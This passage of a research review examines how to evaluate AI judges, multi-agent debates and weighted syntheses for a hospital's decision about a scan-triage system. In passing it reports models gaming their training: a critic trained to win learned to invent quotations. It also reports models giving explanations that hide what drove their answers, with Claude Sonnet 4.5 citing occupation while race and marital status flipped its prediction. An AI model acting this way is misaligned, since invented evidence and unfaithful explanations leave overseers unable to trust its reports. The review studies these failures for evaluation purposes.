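The choice of human raters matters at least as much. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's grades for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's grades did.

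The two panels seem to have measured different things. The experts' ratings varied with the system that wrote the summary, while the crowdworkers' varied mainly with the article being summarised. The experts, unlike the crowdworkers, also saw one another's scores before a second round of rating. The hospital should therefore name the panel behind any claim that a judge agrees with people. Radiologists can assess whether a claim about error rates is true, but a panel of managers might all agree about it and be wrong.

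Averages also hide how much people disagree within one panel. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined three tests in which models graded programming work, such as summaries of code. Researchers usually compare the model's ratings with the median of the human ratings. This favours the model, because a median smooths out individual errors, whereas the usual human baseline compares people's individual ratings with one another.

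In one test, people and GPT-4 rated how well messages explained the reason for a change to a program. On the messages that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the human median was 0.63, while people's agreement with the median of the other raters was 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap looked larger when the researchers compared people with one another, which gave a human score of only 0.40. Picking items on which raters disagree also lowers those raters' agreement scores, so almost any other rater seems better by comparison. On disputed summaries of code, a model seemed to beat people by a wide margin, but so did a person whom the researchers put in the model's place. Overall, the models agreed with the panels less well than a typical human rater did, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

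Ryu and colleagues avoided the problem with medians by comparing the model with each expert separately. Their single figure can still mix points that everybody finds easy with points that divide the experts. The divisive points matter most for the hospital, so the evaluator should report the individual ratings for them.

### Length, order and tone

A model judge may also respond to features unrelated to soundness. Early model judges often preferred whichever answer came first, and some rewarded padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that order now has almost no effect on the language models of 2026, and that all five it tested penalise padding. Several decision models, which return only scores, are still biased towards one position.

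Other tests suggest that the effect of length depends on the model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including Llama, preferred lengthened answers. Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All of them correctly preferred a longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. Swapping the order of the answers, a common remedy for order bias, lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of deliberately tricky cases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that order and especially length still affect models that judge images together with text, which matters if the hospital's judge is also given the scans.

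Tone is a more persistent problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* finds that 2026 models used as judges react to sentiment and signs of authority at least as strongly as older models did. This is the closest evidence on confident style, though an answer can sound confident without citing an authority. A debater who writes that "leading experts agree the system is safe" may get more credit than the evidence justifies. Training debaters to win encourages such tricks, as it did with the critic that learned to invent quotations.

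The hospital can test its own judge by having it score several versions of one argument. If a longer version, a more confident one or a different order changes the soundness score, the judge is responding to presentation. In an equally important second test, the evaluator keeps the style the same but changes one premise to something the brief contradicts, such as an error rate of one in 500 instead of one in 50. The score should then drop. Neither test covers missing replies, which need the same item-by-item check as other omissions.

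### Why a good discussion can reach an unsound conclusion

Some methods grade the discussion instead of its arguments. The best known is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 to score political debates. Its criteria include whether people can take part freely, whether they give reasons for their demands, and whether they respect one another's arguments. Wachsmuth and colleagues left this research out of their review because it mainly concerns how groups communicate rather than how good their arguments are.

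A debate could score well on such an index and still be unsound. Suppose the hospital's two debaters politely acknowledge each other's points and give detailed reasons, but both rely on last year's rota. Every reason they give about the night doctor could then be false. Language models make the problem worse because they can easily produce courteous language and elaborate reasons.

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, measured the process of debate between models more directly. Each debater rates its agreement with a statement from −2 to 2 in every round, and a model judge scores its reasoning from 0 to 1. The researchers, at Virginia Tech, calculate four measures from these figures:

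- *Engagement*: how far debaters change their positions, with well-reasoned changes counting more.
- *Responsiveness*: how often debaters move towards the rest of the group, again with more credit for good reasoning.
- *Influence asymmetry*: how much of the influence belongs to one debater.
- *Balance*: whether disagreement narrows gradually, without a sudden collapse or repeated reversals.

People then read pairs of debates about city planning or politics and chose the one with the better deliberation. Choosing by the average of the four measures gave the same answer in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 56% to 63% for a model judge and 51% to 57% for choosing by whether the debaters reached consensus. However, they were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, which are close to what the measures calculate. The result therefore shows that the measures capture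 those qualities, but not that debates with those qualities reach sound conclusions.

Pitre and colleagues also tested their measures on 100 exam questions with known answers. The average measure correlated at 0.52 to 0.57 with whether the final answer was right. When most debaters started with a wrong answer, debates with high scores recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. Part of this may follow from the definitions, because a group that starts out wrong can recover only if some members change their answers, and two of the measures give higher scores for changes. Accuracy also levelled off or fell when some of the measures were very high.

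A debater that abandons a right answer to join a mistaken majority still counts as responsive if the model judge rates its explanation highly. In Shu's experiment, panels became unanimous but hardly more accurate, which shows how easily this can happen.

The measures also suit the hospital's schedule badly, because Pitre and colleagues designed them for debaters seeking a shared position. The hospital's two debaters keep their assigned sides throughout, so their engagement score would be zero even if every argument were excellent. The hospital could instead count how many objections received a direct reply and how many points each debater conceded. Those counts would show whether the debaters dealt with each other's arguments, and the evaluator could then check whether the replies were true. Pitre and colleagues call their measures "diagnostic tools, not guarantees" and recommend review by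 human experts in the subject when the stakes are high.

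## How can the weighting of considerations be judged?

Board members with different values can rightly weigh the same sound arguments differently, so an evaluator has no correct set of weights to compare the synthesis with.

In a small example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjective judgments by models and people, seven people compared two answers. All seven agreed that one was more carefully qualified and the other more direct, but two preferred the qualified answer overall and five preferred the direct one.

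An evaluator can still check whether a synthesis states its weights, whether the recommendation follows from them, and whether it changes when it should.

### Scores, weights and the flip point

Decision analysts separate how well an option does on a criterion from how much that criterion matters. In the *additive value model*, each option gets a score from 0 to 1 on every criterion, and the criteria get weights that add up to 1. An option's value is

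value = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

Suppose the hospital's options have these invented scores:

| Option | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on now | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Trial first | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If speed has weight *w*, safety has weight 1 − *w*, and the values are

switch on now: 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.5*w*

trial first: 0.3*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.5*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 0.4. Below that *flip point* the trial scores higher, and above it switching on now does. A good synthesis states the flip point and whose weights it used. For example, it might recommend the trial because the medical director gives speed a weight of 0.3, and add that a weight above 0.4 would reverse the recommendation. A board member can then see that choosing 0.35 instead would leave the recommendation unchanged, but choosing 0.5 would reverse it.

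The flip point also depends on the scores. It equals the trial's lead on safety divided by the sum of the two leads, which is 0.4 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.4. If old scans show that the trial deserves only 0.6 for safety, its lead shrinks to 0.2 and the flip point falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The medical director's weight of 0.3 now favours switching on, although the director's values have not changed. The board should therefore check the scores before it argues about weights.

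A weight should reflect both how important a criterion is and how far the options can differ on it, but people often consider only importance. *Swing weighting* takes both into account. The board imagines an option with the worst score on every criterion and chooses the one it would most like to raise from 0 to 1. The board gives that improvement, or swing, 100 points and rates the other swings against it. If safety gets 100 points and speed gets 50, the weight on speed is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33, and the trial wins. If speed gets 80 points instead, its weight rises to 0.44 and switching on now wins.

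Suppose the hospital redraws both scales so that 0 is the worse of its two options and 1 is the better. Then switching on now scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, the trial scores 0 and 1, and the flip point is 0.5. A weight of 0.45 on speed favours switching on now under the old scales but favours the trial under the new ones. A synthesis that reports weights therefore has to include what 0 and 1 mean on each scale.

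### Models supply weights when nobody else does

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, measured the weights behind models' advice on whether patients need emergency care. Advice of this kind can miss an emergency or send someone to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a model should refer anyone whose probability of needing emergency care is above

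1 ÷ (1 + *R*).

With *R* = 10, that is about 9%. The researchers asked each model for this probability and, in a separate query, for its advice. From many such pairs, they worked out which *R* best explained each model's behaviour.

An earlier test found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital. Yamin and colleagues tested leading models on the same 576 cases, and these recognised 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yet all the models they tested could distinguish emergencies from other cases well, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service. Given one emergency and one other case, each model assigned the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time.

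Much of the difference therefore seems to come from weights that nobody had stated. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it recognised rose by about half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Weights do not explain the whole difference, because even at the same rate of false alarms, the service missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities implied. The researchers also could not reproduce the service exactly.

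Models' default priorities follow some patterns. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), models consistently favoured safety over transparency and human autonomy. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), three models answering everyday dilemmas put exploration and personal growth ahead of kindness and connection. But asking a model about its values in general won't show a hospital how the model weighs them in specific cases. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their responses to concrete conflicts. In the concrete conflicts, the models tended to give less priority to broad social values and more to practical and personal ones.

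A list of criteria does not supply weights either. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use the term *silent value completion* for a verdict that depends on an unstated premise about tradeoffs. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol 200 pairs of short answers, each pair in both orders. In every pair, each answer was better on at least one criterion, such as completeness or brevity, and the instructions did not explain how to settle such conflicts. The model still picked a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those it stated no premise about which criterion mattered more. When explicitly told to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted, it picked no winners.

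Six open models running without extended reasoning did not reliably follow that rule. Pan and colleagues showed them only which answer had won each criterion and told them not to count a majority, but the models still picked winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases a model picked the same answer in both orders, and it was always the answer that had won more criteria. Three open models with reasoning switched on almost never broke the rule. The result is still a warning for the hospital, because a synthesiser that counts points will favour whichever side has the longer list.

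Model instances that play stakeholders are not a dependable source of weights either. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had three instances of a small model represent a clinic's intake staff, care provider and scheduler. Each instance rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime. The researchers made 12 comparisons between the roles across four conditions.

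| Ratings | Role clearly puts more weight on its own concern than the others do | Unclear | Clearly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |

Averaging the scores with a formula kept all 12 differences, but only because the formula preserves the order of the scores. A larger model might keep to its roles better. Even so, a hospital that wants to know how night doctors and radiologists would weigh the decision should ask them and record their answers before any debate.

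### Do the stated reasons match what moved the answer?

A synthesis can state weights that had little to do with its recommendation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this with choices between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking them. Each model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers used 400 problems to estimate how strongly each attribute influenced each model, then tested the estimates on 100 new ones.

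The estimates predicted 80% of the models' choices, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute a model named had the largest estimated influence only 61% of the time. Some mismatches were close calls between two attributes. The mismatch rate was 11% in the quarter of cases with the clearest leading attribute, compared with 42% in the quarter with the narrowest lead.

Freedman and Toni also examined cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one with the largest estimated influence. Hiding the attribute with the largest estimated influence changed the choice in 59% of these cases, while hiding the named one changed it in 36%. In another scenario, about hospital cybersecurity plans with six attributes, two models named the most influential attribute 64% and 56% of the time.

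Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that models can learn to report more accurately how heavily they weigh different considerations. They trained GPT-4o on examples of choices, such as between flats, that followed random weights the model never saw. When they asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights it actually used. After training on accurate reports, the correlation rose to 0.74, and the model also got better at reporting weights that the researchers had not trained into it. The highest correlation they cite for people is about 0.80, so a board member's account of their own weights also needs checking.

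An explanation can also leave out an influence altogether. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations generally help predict their behaviour, but it includes a case where the explanation was misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000, citing occupation as the main reason and mentioning neither race nor marital status. The model reversed its prediction when the researchers changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced but kept the occupation the same.

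### Four tests of a synthesis

Because stated reasons are unreliable, an evaluator should change the inputs and see what happens to the recommendation. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, similarly counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and altering it changes what follows.

The hospital can edit the record of a finished debate and ask for a new synthesis. This isolates the synthesiser's weighting better than rerunning the whole debate, which would change many messages at once. The table assumes the invented scores above and a stated weight of 0.3 on speed.

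| Change | Correct response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the decisive argument, that the system may put a dangerous scan last | Recommend switching on now | The recommendation rested on something else |
| Repeat a weak argument about retraining staff in three different wordings | No change | The synthesiser counts points |
| Swap the order of the two cases, or the instances that argue them | No change | Position or authorship affects the result |
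| Raise the stated weight on speed from 0.3 to 0.5 | Recommend switching on now, with the same facts and considerations | The synthesiser uses its own weights, or bends the facts |

In the first test, switching on now should win because it would be faster than the trial and, without the risk of a misplaced scan, about as safe. But deleting the argument about that risk may not be enough, since the synthesiser can generate the same argument. Freedman and Toni also tried setting an attribute to the same level for both options. The hospital could likewise state in the brief that both options carry the same risk of misplaced scans.

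Repeating a consideration can change the weights without anyone deciding to. Suppose the board gives speed 30 points and safety 70. If the synthesis lists "radiologists read urgent scans sooner" and "doctors get urgent reports sooner" as separate criteria worth 30 points each, speed has 60 points out of 130. Its weight rises from 0.30 to 0.46, which reverses the recommendation.

Order effects have faded in many tests of model judges, but they can still dominate a choice between competing goals. In a second experiment, Boresta and colleagues asked models to take the viewpoint of a patient, a physician or an operations manager and choose between plans for an emergency department. One plan in each pair had shorter waits, and the other kept a minor injuries unit open for fewer hours. The choices depended largely on which plan came first. Knowing the plans' waits and opening hours improved predictions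 of the choices in only two of six combinations of model and role.

For the test of changed priorities, the hospital should try several weights, such as 0.2, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.6. The recommendation should flip once, between 0.35 and 0.45. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) similarly argues that AI decision support should be able to favour a different option when an organisation's legitimate priorities change.

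Some models can follow a stated weighting. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that models' tradeoffs shift predictably when a prompt tells them to prioritise a goal. In the triage experiment by Yamin and colleagues, GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated cost ratio closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to the ratio when they used little or no reasoning.

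Each version needs several runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating one run as definitive evidence of faithfulness, because models' outputs vary. If the original record leads to the trial in nine runs out of ten and the edited one does so in eight, the edit probably had little effect, but if the count falls to one, the removed argument mattered.

### Do considerations and preferences line up?

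Political scientists also lack an answer key when they evaluate citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy question. One of their measures is the *Deliberative Reason Index* (DRI). Participants rate how far they agree with a list of statements about the topic, and then they rank the policy options. The index is high when people who agree about the statements also agree, to the same degree, about the options. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, defines it as

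DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ *n*) × Σ |*c* − *p*|,

where *n* is the number of pairs of participants and the sum runs over all pairs. For each pair, *c* is the rank correlation between their ratings of the statements, and *p* is the rank correlation between their rankings of the options. A rank correlation is 1 when two people put the items in the same order and −1 when their orders are opposite.

Here is an invented example with two board members:

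| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreement from 1 to 7* | | |
| A misplaced scan is worse than a slow one | 7 | 6 |
| We don't know how the system performs on our machines | 5 | 5 |
| Long waits at night are harming patients | 3 | 1 |
| Staff will adapt easily | 2 | 2 |
| *Rank of each option* | | |
| Trial first | 1 | 2 |
| Switch on now with nightly checks | 2 | 1 |
| Switch on now | 3 | 3 |

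The rank correlation between the two members is 0.8 for their ratings and 0.5 for their rankings. With a single pair, the index is 1 − 2 × |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.4. If a discussion leads member 2 to put the trial first, the rankings match and the index rises to 1 − 2 × |0.8 − 1| = 0.6. A high index does not require agreement, however. Two people who rank both the statements and the options in exactly opposite orders score a perfect 1, because they disagree as much about what to do as about the considerations.

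Flechtner used the index to compare groups of five model instances with real assemblies on 12 topics, such as climate policy and healthcare. The 1,980 runs covered 11 setups of leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. A third of the runs were controls, in which the instances answered the survey twice without discussion. In the rest, they discussed the topic for two rounds, with either brief or detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The models' DRI and diversity figures below come from the runs with detailed instructions.

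| Measure | People | Model groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion (0–4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The models' discussions scored as well as people's on an automated measure of respect and reasoning, but they raised the index less than a third as much. The 95% interval for the models' gain runs from −0.004 to 0.076, so the true gain may be zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, came on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on two topics where values conflict more, Swiss healthcare reform and a policy on begging in Uppsala. These differences between topics are suggestive at best, since there were only 12 topics.

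Diversity here is the average distance between participants' survey answers. The model groups started out about a third as diverse as the humans, and even groups that mixed models from different companies reached a diversity of only 9.5. Human participants moved closer together as they talked, while the model groups moved slightly apart. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, by contrast, group members began with assigned answers and drifted towards the same one.

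In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner also tried to add diversity by giving the instances viewpoints drawn from real participants' answers. Diversity before discussion rose to 27.7, above the human level, but the index did not improve. Agreement increased about the considerations but not about the options. Flechtner did not test debaters who argue for assigned sides, as the hospital's do, but the pilot gives reason to doubt that assigning different views is enough to make a group connect its considerations with its choices.

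The index can show whether considerations and preferences line up, but it can't show whether the weights are right. Five identical instances would get a perfect score however badly they weighed the risks, which is why Flechtner reports diversity alongside it. The index can also penalise a legitimate difference in values. Suppose two board members rate every statement the same way but rank the options in opposite orders because one cares more about speed. Unless the survey includes statements about priorities, such as the first one in the example, they will look inconsistent. (The formula then gives −3, although Flechtner describes the scale as running from −1 to 1.)

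The hospital could make better use of the index by surveying its board rather than its debaters. Members would answer before and after reading the synthesis, and a higher score afterwards would suggest that it had helped them connect their concerns with their choices.

### Should people choose the weights?

If no weights are correct, a synthesis could show the result under several weightings and leave the choice to the board. Flechtner's conclusion supports this because it accepts models as tools for human reasoning but not as participants whose own judgments carry weight. Yamin and colleagues also hold that no single weighting is right for everyone, because a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably accept different risks. *CritLens* (2026), a tool for making decisions from reviews, lets people adjust the model's initial weights because people often form different preferences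 after exploring the evidence.

Sometimes the board does not need weights. The manual *Multi-criteria analysis* has a chapter on decisions without weights, which starts from a table of how each option performs. If one option is at least as good as the others on every criterion and better on one, the board can choose it from the table alone.

When the criteria conflict, board members may still agree on a range of acceptable weights. Pan and colleagues propose naming a winner only if the same option wins under every weighting that people consider acceptable. If the hospital's board puts the weight on speed between 0.2 and 0.35, the trial wins at every weight in that range. If the range is 0.3 to 0.5, the synthesis should report that the board's priorities do not determine a winner.

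Assuming even a modest range of weights adds some risk of error. Pan and colleagues tried the method on 30,425 comparisons in which people had rated two AI systems on four criteria and chosen an overall winner. Requiring the winner to be no worse on any criterion settled 78.0% of the comparisons. Restricting the weights to between 0.2 and 0.4 settled another 2.5%. Where the person had preferred one system, these additional verdicts contradicted that preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the verdicts reached without weights.

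Even when people set the weights, the synthesiser still chooses which criteria, scores and weightings to display, and each choice can tilt the result. In another dataset, Pan and colleagues replaced each person's scores on the criteria with the average of three other people's scores and kept the decision rule the same. Disagreement with the person's overall choice rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. A board that sets its own weights but accepts the model's scores may therefore reach a decision its members would not have made.

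People's weights also change depending on how they are asked for them and when one criterion is split into two. Averaging several people's weights can produce a result that most of them disagree with. If three board members give speed weights of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.75, the average is 0.45, which favours switching on now, although two of the three prefer the trial. The synthesis should show each member's weight next to the flip point instead of averaging them.

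Offering several weightings can also be a way to avoid giving advice. In *Are We Aligned?*, more than half of some models' answers about conflicts between fairness and privacy showed no clear preference. The hospital's board asked for a recommendation, so the synthesis should give one under stated weights, identify the flip point, and let the board change the weights. If the board hasn't supplied weights and the plausible range includes the flip point, the synthesis should give a conditional recommendation for each side of it.

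Some priorities can't be expressed as weights. A board member might refuse any system that misplaces more than one dangerous scan in 500, however much time it saves. The additive model can't represent that refusal, because a large enough gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety. Pan and colleagues note that vetoes need a separate rule, which the synthesis should apply before weighing the remaining options.
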